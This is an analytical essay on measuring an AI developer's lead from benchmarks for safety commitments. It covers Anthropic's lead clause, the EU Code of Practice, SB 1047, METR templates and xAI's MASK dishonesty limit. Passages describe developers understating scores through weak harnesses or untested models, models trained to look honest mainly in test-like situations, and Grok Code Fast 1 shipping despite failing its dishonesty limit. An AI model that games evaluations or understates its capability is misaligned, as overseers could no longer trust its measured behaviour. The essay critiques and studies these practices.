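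Events in September 2026 show how these purposes can call for different promises. On 9 September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied on Artificial Analysis's main index, so a competitor watching that index would have seen no single leader. But OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its safety policy. A promise to hold back the most dangerous hacking model might have bound OpenAI alone, while a promise not to lead the visible race would have bound both companies or neither, depending on how it treated ties. OpenAI's classification doesn't compare Astra with Anthropic's models, so it doesn't prove that Astra was more dangerous. The purposes differ most clearly when a company keeps a dangerous model secret, because nobody reacts to the model but it is still dangerous.

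Anthropic's lead clause concerns models that automate AI research, which considerably narrows the choice of benchmarks. Scores in competition mathematics or office work matter only as indirect evidence. The relevant facts are whether a competitor is close to the same threshold and how careful it is.

Knowing a commitment's purpose rarely narrows the choice to a single test, though. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for particular domains, including cybersecurity, and can score a model on as few as two benchmarks in a domain. Replacing one of two benchmarks could easily change the leader. A company that hasn't written down the purpose of its promise could choose whichever purpose suits it, as easily as it could choose a favorable leaderboard.

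### Turning a gap in points into months

A lead clause uses up time, so it would help to measure the lead in time too. If the best models improve at a steady rate,

lead in months = 12 × gap in points/points gained per year

Epoch AI estimates that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024 and by about 15 points a year since April 2024. The choice of rate hardly matters, since a two-point gap equals 1.7 months of progress in the top score at the lower rate and 1.6 months at the higher one.

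The error in the scores matters much more. The 90% intervals for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro extend about three points either side of their scores. If those errors were independent, the 90% margin for the difference would be about 4.4 points. A model with a two-point lead could then be anywhere from two months behind to five and a half months ahead. The errors are probably not independent, because both scores depend on many of the same benchmarks. With a correlation of 0.75, the margin would halve and the range would run from roughly level to three and a half months ahead. Even with the narrower range, a company that considers two months significant could not tell whether the lead is that large.

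The conversion also assumes that competitors improve at the average rate, starting from their latest public model. Epoch AI's September table allows a test of this assumption on four OpenAI models that led when they appeared. The estimate in the table below is the gap to the best model from another company, converted to time at 14 points a year. The last column shows how long another company took to beat the OpenAI model's score.

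| Model and release date | Gap | Estimated lead | Time until another company passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 7.5 points | 6.4 months | 3.4 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.1 points | 2.6 months | 3.4 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 3.6 points | 3.1 months | 3.2 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 5.8 points | 5.0 months | 1.5 months |

The estimate was close for GPT-5.4 Pro and somewhat short for GPT-5, but it was far too long for the two models with the largest leads. Four cases are not many, but they suggest caution about leads that look clear. A company that planned a four-month delay based on GPT-5.5 Pro's apparent five-month lead would have lost first place in under seven weeks.

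How many months open models lag behind closed ones depends heavily on how points are converted to time. Epoch AI reports that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones in 2026 by an average of eight points, or four months. At a rate of 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months. Epoch AI also compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Models improve in jumps, so the same number of points can take very different amounts of time.

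Months are still the right unit for a lead clause, because a company needs to know how long it can wait before a competitor catches up. But a score gap is too rough a guide to that time to establish a lead of a month or two. The objection therefore succeeds against a promise that depends only on ranking first. It is much weaker against a promise that states its purpose and applies only when the lead is large, though the companies making such promises are rarely that far apart.

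### Models that leaderboards leave out

Even a perfectly stable leaderboard ranks only the models its evaluators can test. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. If that model was stronger than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was further ahead than any public ranking showed. Shelving the release kept OpenAI's public rank lower but did not remove any risk from having the model inside the company.

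GPT-5.5 Pro's apparent lead in April 2026 may not have been real, because Anthropic was holding back its Mythos model at the time. If Amodei is right about the lead Anthropic gave up by doing so, the company was ahead when public data showed OpenAI five months ahead. Epoch AI listed an early version of Mythos Preview and an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematics in its data, but it had no index score for either.

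Even a public release may not show how capable a company's underlying model is. Fable 5 is a version of Claude Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. When it was released, independent testers couldn't evaluate Mythos 5 itself, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website. The safeguards made Fable 5 refuse some requests, which testers could either count as failures or pass to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis passed them on in about 8% of tasks. If Opus 4.8 succeeded on 60% of those tasks, counting them all as failures would have lowered Fable 5's score by roughly 4.8 points, nearly its whole lead on Artificial Analysis's index.

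Public rankings can miss unreleased models, and how much this matters depends on the commitment. A pledge to release only models that trail the frontier can ignore them, because its purpose is to avoid showing competitors a new target. Anthropic's lead clause covers models the company has developed or will soon develop, so public rankings can miss the most important ones.

Anthropic has promised that if it determines that an unreleased model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from automated research or dangerous goals than the models it has already analysed, it will publish an analysis within 30 days. This would help outsiders judge the first condition of the lead clause, but both they and Anthropic would still know little about the unreleased models of OpenAI or Google.

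### The incentive to rank first and the incentive not to

Developers usually want to rank first. OpenAI launched Astra as "the world's best computer use model" and quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, who called it the best model his organisation had ever tested. Anthropic had Artificial Analysis test Fable 5 before release, and the firm announced on launch day that the model ranked first. Both practices show that companies work to present themselves as leaders, though neither is dishonest. Meta was accused of submitting a special version of Llama 4, which suggests that some companies may go further.

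A lead clause creates the opposite incentive, because a company that ranks first may have to delay its next model. It could avoid the delay without publishing anything false by citing an index on which it comes second, leaving its best model untested, running its own model in a plain harness, or quoting a competitor's most carefully tuned score.

There is far less evidence that companies have done this. The dispute over Claude 3 had some of these features, since Anthropic's launch post acknowledged that a newer version of GPT-4 had higher scores, and defenders of the release used that comparison. But acknowledging a competitor's better result is ordinary honesty, and Anthropic presented Claude 3 as ahead. The July 2026 change to Anthropic's threshold made the lead clause harder to trigger, which a company trying to avoid the clause would also want. But Anthropic gave a plausible reason for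 the change, based on the pace of progress rather than rank.

Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met the threshold is evidence against the suspicion. A company that mainly wanted to avoid the lead clause would have had good reason to keep denying that it had met the threshold. But the announcement came in a document for investors, who may like the idea of AI that speeds up its own development, and companies face legal risks if they mislead investors. The announcement is also a weak test of the incentive, because Anthropic could still avoid a delay by concluding that a competitor was close behind.

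A company's incentives make it reasonable to infer that it might understate its rank, but there are no known cases of this. That is not very reassuring, because lead clauses are new and the relevant decisions are private.

Marketing gives outsiders some protection, because a company that tells customers it has the best model will look bad if it tells regulators that it is behind. However, the company can often defend both statements. Its model may be the best at computer use but behind in AI research, or the company may lead today but expect a competitor to catch up soon.

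### The cost of a false trigger and a missed one

A company that has to act on uncertain rankings can make two mistakes. It can delay when it isn't really ahead (a false trigger) or carry on when it is (a missed trigger). Let *F* be the cost of a false trigger, *M* the cost of a missed one, and *q* the probability that the company has a significant lead. The expected cost of delaying is (1 − *q*)*F* and the expected cost of carrying on is *qM*, so delaying is better when

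*q* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If a missed trigger and a false trigger are equally bad, the company should delay once it is more likely than not to be ahead. If a missed trigger is nine times as bad, it should delay once the probability that it is ahead reaches 10%. Anthropic's clause requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. If that means 90% confidence, the clause makes sense only if a false trigger is at least nine times as bad as a missed one.

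Anthropic could argue that a false trigger is very harmful, because a careful company that stops by mistake could permanently lose its place to a careless one, along with its influence over how others behave. A missed trigger may also turn out to be harmless if the company's safety work was adequate anyway or an accident never happens.

But a company can correct a false trigger once it notices a competitor catching up, since the duty to delay then ends. If competitors release their best models quickly, the mistake might last only weeks. A missed trigger could contribute to an irreversible catastrophe, and it would waste the period when extra safety work was easiest. A nine-to-one ratio in favour of carrying on is therefore hard to defend unless the nearest competitor is both very close and much less careful.

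The two errors also affect different people, since the company and its investors bear most of the lost revenue from a false trigger, while the public would bear most of the harm from a missed one. Suppose a false trigger causes a loss of 3 units to the company and none to the rest of society, and a missed trigger causes a loss of 1 unit to the company and 8 to everyone else. If the company considered only its own losses, it would delay only if it was at least 75% sure of its lead, but counting everyone's losses, it should delay at 25%. In a near tie, where the probability may be close to 50%, the company and the public would want opposite decisions even if they agreed on every benchmark score.

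## Stating a commitment without an arbitrary choice of benchmark

A company could settle most disputes about its rank by naming one leaderboard in its promise, together with a version, a harness and a date. Everyone would then know whether the promise applied, but the answer would depend on details that someone else could reasonably have chosen differently. A better rule would meet five tests:

- Outsiders can apply it themselves.
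- No single benchmark or set of weights decides the result.
- Adding or removing an irrelevant model makes no difference.
- The rule still works after evaluators retire a benchmark.
- It is hard to game, whether the company wants to claim a lead or avoid one.

### Leading under every weighting

One way to avoid choosing weights is to count one model as ahead of another only if it would lead under every choice of positive weights. This is equivalent to dominance, in which the first model scores at least as high as the second on every listed benchmark and higher on at least one.

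To see why, let *dᵢ* be model A's score minus model B's on benchmark *i*, and let *wᵢ* be the weight of that benchmark. The weights are positive and add up to 1. A's lead in the weighted mean is

*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *wₙdₙ*

If A dominates B, none of the differences is negative and at least one is positive, so the sum is positive for every choice of positive weights.

If A does not dominate B, the models may have identical scores, in which case the sum is always 0 and A never leads. Otherwise, B scores higher on some benchmark *j*, so *dⱼ* is negative. Give that benchmark a weight of 1 − ε and divide ε among the others. A's lead is then at most

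(1 − ε)*dⱼ* + ε*M*

where *M* is A's largest advantage on any other benchmark. When ε is small enough, this is negative and B leads. A therefore leads under every positive weighting if and only if it dominates B.

In the invented example of five benchmarks, B dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other, so a company that won't choose weights can't say whether A or B is ahead.

Dominance has some advantages. Adding or removing C can't affect the comparison between A and B, and the result doesn't depend on whether a point on one benchmark is worth as much as a point on another. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule dominance out, because the theorem applies to rules that rank every pair of models, and dominance leaves some pairs unordered.

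Someone still has to choose the list of benchmarks. Adding a benchmark can end A's dominance over B, but it can't make B dominate A, because A is still ahead on at least one of the original benchmarks. A company could therefore escape a lead clause by getting just one benchmark added on which its model did badly.

### The cost of a longer list

A longer list seems less arbitrary, but it makes dominance rarer. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, so that each has a 50% chance of winning on any benchmark, and the results are independent. The chance that one of them wins on all *n* benchmarks is

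2 × (1/2)ⁿ

This is 6.25% for five benchmarks and 0.2% for ten.

Real results depend on general ability, so dominance is more common when one model is much stronger. The table shows the chance that either model dominates the other in the earlier example, where general ability explains 80% of the variance in scores.

| General advantage of the stronger model | Five benchmarks | Ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
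| None | 6% | 0.2% |
| 2 points | 10% | 0.9% |
| 5 points | 30% | 9% |
| 10 points | 75% | 56% |
| 20 points | 99.6% | 99% |

Dominance is a good test for large leads but is nearly useless for small ones. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each won on several benchmarks in September 2026, so a lead clause based on dominance would not have bound OpenAI or Anthropic. That may be the right result in a near tie, but the leading companies are nearly tied so often that the clause would seldom apply to them.

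### Counting the weightings

A less strict rule would use the share of weightings that put a model ahead. In the invented example, A leads B when the first three benchmarks have a combined weight *w* above about 0.455. If every value of *w* from 0 to 1 counts equally, A leads for 54.5% of them.

Decision researchers have a general version of this calculation called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, which Risto Lahdelma, Joonas Hokkanen and Pekka Salminen introduced in 1998. It suits decisions where the people responsible can't agree on weights or don't want to state them. A computer draws thousands of random sets of weights, varies the scores within their margins of error and ranks the options each time. The share of draws in which an option comes first measures how widely acceptable it is as the winner.

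The method still needs a range of weights to draw from, and the result can depend heavily on that range. The table shows the results for A and B under several ranges, without accounting for errors in the scores.

| Weights considered | Share in which A leads B |
|---|---|
| *w* from 0 to 1 | 54.5% |
| All five weights vary freely | 75% |
| *w* from 0.4 to 0.6 | 73% |
| *w* from 0.3 to 0.5 | 23% |

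A does better than in the first row because the three benchmarks that favour it get 60% of the total weight on average when all five weights vary freely. Counting those three as one benchmark would reduce A's share. The method therefore replaces the argument over which set of weights to use with an argument over which sets are reasonable.

That can still be progress, because people may agree on limits for the weights even when they disagree about exact values. Suppose they agree that each of the five benchmarks deserves at least 10%. B could still lead, for instance if benchmark 4, where it does best relative to A, had a weight of 60%. If they agree on a minimum of 16%, A leads under every weighting they would accept. But 16% is close to the 20% each benchmark would get under equal weighting, so they would already have to agree on most of the weighting.

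A high threshold also makes the range less important. A clause that applied when A led under more than half of the weightings would apply in some rows of the table but not others. If it required 90%, it would not apply in any row.

Irrelevant models can affect the share of first places. If A's developer submitted a slightly different version of A, the two versions would split A's first places. Comparing the company's best model with each rival separately, as in the table, avoids this. The method also treats points on different benchmarks as comparable, which dominance does not.

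### Triggers that need one benchmark or all of them

A promise could apply when a company is ahead on at least one listed benchmark, or only when it is ahead on all of them. With two evenly matched companies and five independent benchmarks, requiring a lead on all five would bind neither company 94% of the time, and requiring a lead on at least one would bind both companies in those same cases.

Binding both companies may be acceptable if both have made the promise, because neither loses ground to the other by keeping it. But if only one has made it, that company will have to slow down almost constantly while its rival does not.

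The two triggers also differ in how easily a company can avoid them. If the trigger requires a lead on every benchmark, the company can avoid it with one poor result, which it can get by testing its model carelessly. If a lead on any benchmark is enough, the company has to keep all its scores down. However, a trigger that requires only one lead can be met by chance. If each of ten independent comparisons has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a lead, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

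Neither trigger would have settled the dispute over Claude 3, because the answer depended on which version of GPT-4 counted as the rival. A rule also has to specify which version of a rival model counts.

A margin makes the outcome less likely to depend on chance differences in scores. For example, a clause could apply if a company leads by more than 4 points on at least one benchmark and does not trail by more than 4 points on any. In the invented example, A would not meet this condition, because it trails B by 8 and 7 points on the last two benchmarks.

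When scores within a margin count as level, models can't always be ranked consistently. With a 4-point margin, a model at 74% is level with one at 71%, which is level with one at 68%, yet the first is ahead of the third. A lead clause can still work if it compares the company directly with each rival and doesn't need a full ranking.

A margin also leaves a sharp boundary, so a company that leads by 4.1 points has a duty and one that leads by 3.9 does not. A company could soften this by making the duty grow with the lead, for instance by promising to delay for half the number of months it estimates it is ahead. An error of one month in that estimate would change the delay by only about two weeks. These estimates are rough, but an error would no longer determine whether the company had any duty at all.

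### Rules that exempt weaker models

Several rules use something close to dominance to decide which models need less scrutiny. This reverses the effect of disagreement between benchmarks. A model qualifies only if it is weaker on every benchmark, so mixed results lead to stricter treatment. Adding benchmarks also makes these rules more cautious, whereas it would make a lead clause based on dominance apply less often.

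METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. The developer fills in a limit for each of several benchmarks, such as MMLU and HumanEval, set conservatively below the best scores of early 2024. It also sets limits on tests related to biology, hacking and AI research. Lighter rules apply only while a model scores below every limit and has no special training on chemical or biological data. If the model exceeds any limit, the developer takes stricter measures, including more intensive tests for dangerous capabilities.

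METR describes simple benchmarks as only a rough proxy for dangerous capabilities, so it makes more sense to use them as an alarm than as proof of danger. Outsiders could check whether the developer follows the rule, since it would publish its scores with each release. But the developer chooses the limits and can change them with a committee's approval.

An early version of SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety, also compared models on every benchmark. The April 2024 text, the California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered two kinds of model:

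- models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- models trained with enough computing power to perform about as well as a model of that size from 2024, or better, on commonly used benchmarks

A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" if its model would have "lower performance on all benchmarks" relevant to this definition than a reference model, and no greater general capability. The reference model could be one outside the bill's scope that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, or one that already had an exemption.

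The developer could decide this before training, so it had to predict the scores. It had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. If it made an honest mistake, it could still comply by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until it met the bill's other requirements.

California's SB 1047 didn't name the benchmarks. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) shows that the March version had also relied on "commonly used benchmarks". That wording would have let the law keep up as tests changed, but a developer could have argued that a test on which its model did well was not common enough to count.

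Legislators later removed the exemption, and the California Assembly's *SB 1047* lists the removal among the amendments intended to clarify and strengthen the bill. Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* objects that the exemption had handled false alarms very well, because a developer whose model was behind the best models known to be safe only had to point that out. *Thoughts on SB 1047* also argues against the change, saying that it raised costs without improving safety. Both are right that the exemption was useful for clearly weaker models, but it would have done little for a model that was weaker overall and better on one test. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, so nobody learned how the exemption would have worked in practice.

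### The EU's comparison with a safe model

The EU has a similar rule in use. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to comply with parts of the AI Act. It allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to a particular risk. The new model has to meet three conditions:

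- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to" the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A qualifying model does not need testing by independent outside evaluators. The developer must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and first demonstrates that Opus is safe.

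The comparison is separate for each risk, so a developer can't offset a higher score in hacking with a lower one in biology. The other two conditions also mean that benchmark scores alone can't decide the matter. But the developer usually chooses and runs the benchmarks, and it benefits if the new model scores low. The Code calls for strong prompting and tools during evaluations, partly to prevent scores from understating what a model can do.

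If each new model became the reference for the next, the Code's margin could let a series of small increases add up to a large one. The Code avoids this by requiring a reference model either to have completed a full risk assessment or to have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. A model that skipped the full assessment because it was similar to an older one cannot become a reference. SB 1047 allowed exempt models to serve as references, but it required each new model to score lower than the last, so increases could not accumulate.

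Using an older model is a weaker option, because a model that was already on the market may never have had a full assessment. However, the Code excludes such a model if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the full process.

### References that grow old

A fixed reference date or model turns a comparison with competitors into an absolute threshold, because later releases can't change it. Nobody then has to decide who is currently ahead, but the rule becomes outdated over time.

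METR's template and the April version of SB 1047 both refer to the performance level of 2024 models, which more models exceed as the technology improves. A fixed threshold for computing power can also cover more models over time. The chairs who led the Code's drafting warn, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that hundreds of models could pass the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They had written the Code assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have the Act's extra duties.

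Other thresholds weaken over time. Zvi argues that this happened to SB 1047 once the bill covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train. As computing became cheaper, a developer could train a stronger model for the same money without being covered by the bill.

Whether ageing is a defect depends on what the reference is meant to measure. If a score indicates the ability to help with a biological attack, a model with that score is just as dangerous after many others reach it. But a score used only to identify the most advanced models becomes misleading once ordinary models exceed it.

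A rule can update its reference without following every new release. The EU Code does this by allowing newer models to become references once they have been fully assessed. The level then rises when a developer shows that a stronger model is acceptably safe, not simply because a competitor has released one.

Another part of the EU's approach does depend on competitors' models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, requires strong protection against theft unless a model is worse than at least one that anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from a model worse than a free one. It would be a bad way to decide whether a model is safe to release, because someone else's dangerous release could remove the developer's own duties.

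### One benchmark with a fixed limit

The easiest rule to state is a fixed limit on one benchmark. Magic, which develops AI for programming, committed to plan a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once its models reached 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. METR's template lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 48.8%, so the limit was close to the level of a leading model in mid-2024. The 48.8% score covers only problems from April and May 2024. LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems, so a 50% limit also has to specify the dates of the problems it covers.

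xAI set a limit on dishonesty. xAI (2025) published its *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August 2025. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the rule that a system may be deployed only if its dishonesty rate on MASK is "less than 1 out of 2". MASK tests whether a model says what it believes when it is under pressure to lie. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) defines a lie as a statement that the model knows is false and intends others to accept as true.

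Six days after the framework, xAI published a model card for Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that its MASK result was 71.9%, well over the limit, but xAI released the model anyway. In the card, as quoted in the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI explained that the model was meant for programming and that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. xAI also considered it less capable than Grok 4 in areas that could be misused.

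The stated rule had no exception for programming models. Gallagher adds that loss of control may be a greater danger with a model that acts on its own, as programming agents do. xAI could reasonably argue that a test of lying in conversation is weak evidence of how a model behaves while programming, but that argument supports a different rule, and xAI should have made it before it knew the result.

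The choice of settings can also decide whether a model passes. Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives the model a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without it, so it was under the limit with reasoning and over it without. Customers could use either setting, and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) presents the ability to skip reasoning as a feature for users who need quick answers. A cautious rule would apply the limit to the worst-scoring setting available to customers.

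Gallagher reports a 49% honesty rate for a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, but she almost certainly means dishonesty, because she describes the figure as just below the limit. On a test of 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 points, so a result of 49% could not show that the true rate was below 50%.

The test has also changed. xAI used a modified version of MASK for Grok 4.20, and the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists a test called "MASK-Rectified". xAI published the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* on 12 August 2026 and corrected its MASK result five days later. There may be good reasons for these changes, but a limit of 50% means little unless the rule also specifies the version of the test.

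A developer may also improve a model's score more than its behaviour. xAI penalises undesirable behaviour during training, partly in situations designed to provoke it. This is a sensible way to make a model more honest, but if those situations resemble the test, the model may learn to be honest mainly in such situations.

AI Lab Watch's most important objection is that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe, so a dangerous model could pass and a fairly harmless one could fail. Still, critics could identify xAI's breach within weeks because the company had committed to a number. Nobody outside Anthropic could do the same for a commitment that depends on a "significant lead". Tying a promise to a single benchmark makes it easy to check, but also easy to satisfy without making models safer.

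### Letting someone else choose the tests

Every rule so far requires someone to choose benchmarks, weights, margins or a reference model. If the company can't avoid this choice, it can at least have someone else make it before the results are known.

Gallagher compares this to accounting. In the United States, an independent board overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting standards, so companies do not write the rules for their own audits. She also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their plan, a government would choose the outcomes it wants, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them.

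If those regulatory bodies compete, a company might look for one whose tests rank it second, just as it could look for a favourable leaderboard. The government could prevent this by assigning each company to a body or by requiring all the bodies to use the same test of who leads.

An independent body could publish the list of tests, the harness and the margin a year in advance. It would also need a plan for replacing tests that become too easy. For example, it could run the old and new tests side by side for a few months and report both results before switching. This would show whether a change in the leader came from the models or from the new test.

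The body could also draw the tests at random from a larger pool after companies submit their models. No company could then hold back on only the tests that count. But with a small draw, the result depends more on luck. Suppose the pool has 20 benchmarks and model A is better than model B on 12 of them. If the body draws five and names the model that wins most of them the leader, A leads only 70% of the time. If A is better on 16 of the 20, it leads 97% of the time. Running the whole pool would be more accurate where the budget allows, and the body could still draw fresh questions at random to stop companies from preparing for them.

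### Letting someone else judge the lead

A fixed list of tests would not be enough for Anthropic's lead clause, because the clause depends on models that competitors have not released. An outside panel could examine unreleased models at several companies in confidence and announce only whether one company had a significant lead. Evaluators working inside each company could give the panel evidence that neither the public nor a competitor should see.

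Such a panel could consider evidence that benchmarks miss, including how much research a model does without help. It could also publish its reasons with the secrets removed, so that each decision would help make "significant" more precise. But outsiders could not repeat its work, and the panel could misjudge if a company hid its best model. It would also need every leading company to cooperate, including any that had made no commitment.

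The panel's independence would be important because a company may prefer a particular judgement about its rank. The EU Code requires outside evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but the developer appoints them. A panel that the companies jointly funded and none of them could dismiss would be a stronger safeguard for such judgements.

A joint agreement could make rank less important. If all the leading companies promised to slow down whenever any of them reached an absolute threshold, they would not have to establish which of them was ahead. They would still need to verify whether a company had reached the threshold and decide what to do about a company that refused to join. An exception for that company would bring back the escape clause and the problem of judging how close a careless competitor is.

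A single company could improve a lead clause without waiting for such an agreement. It could ask an outside panel to publish a list of AI research tests in advance, and promise to delay if its model leads each rival under at least 90% of the agreed weightings. The panel could estimate the lead in months, and the delay could last half that long. The numbers would still involve judgement, but the company could no longer choose them after seeing whether they would require a delay.

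The table compares the main rules with the five tests. It assumes that scores are public, except for the panel.

| Rule | Outsiders can apply it | No single benchmark or weighting decides | Irrelevant models make no difference | Survives retired benchmarks | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First on a named index | Yes | No, the index fixes the weights | Depends on the index | No, unless the rule covers revisions | No |
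| Ahead on all benchmarks | Yes | No, each one can block it | Yes | Only with planned replacements | No, one weak score avoids the duty |
| Ahead on any benchmark by a margin | Yes | No, each one can trigger it | Yes | Only with planned replacements | Fairly hard to avoid |
| Ahead under 90% of weightings | Yes, if the range is public | Mostly | Yes, if it compares pairs | Only with planned replacements | Partly |
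| Exempt if below a reference model on all benchmarks | Yes | No, each one can end the exemption | Yes, once the reference is fixed | Only with new tests of the reference | Partly, if outsiders check for low effort |
| Fixed limit on one benchmark | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Judgement by an independent panel | No | Yes | Yes, if the panel ignores them | Yes | Depends on access to unreleased models |
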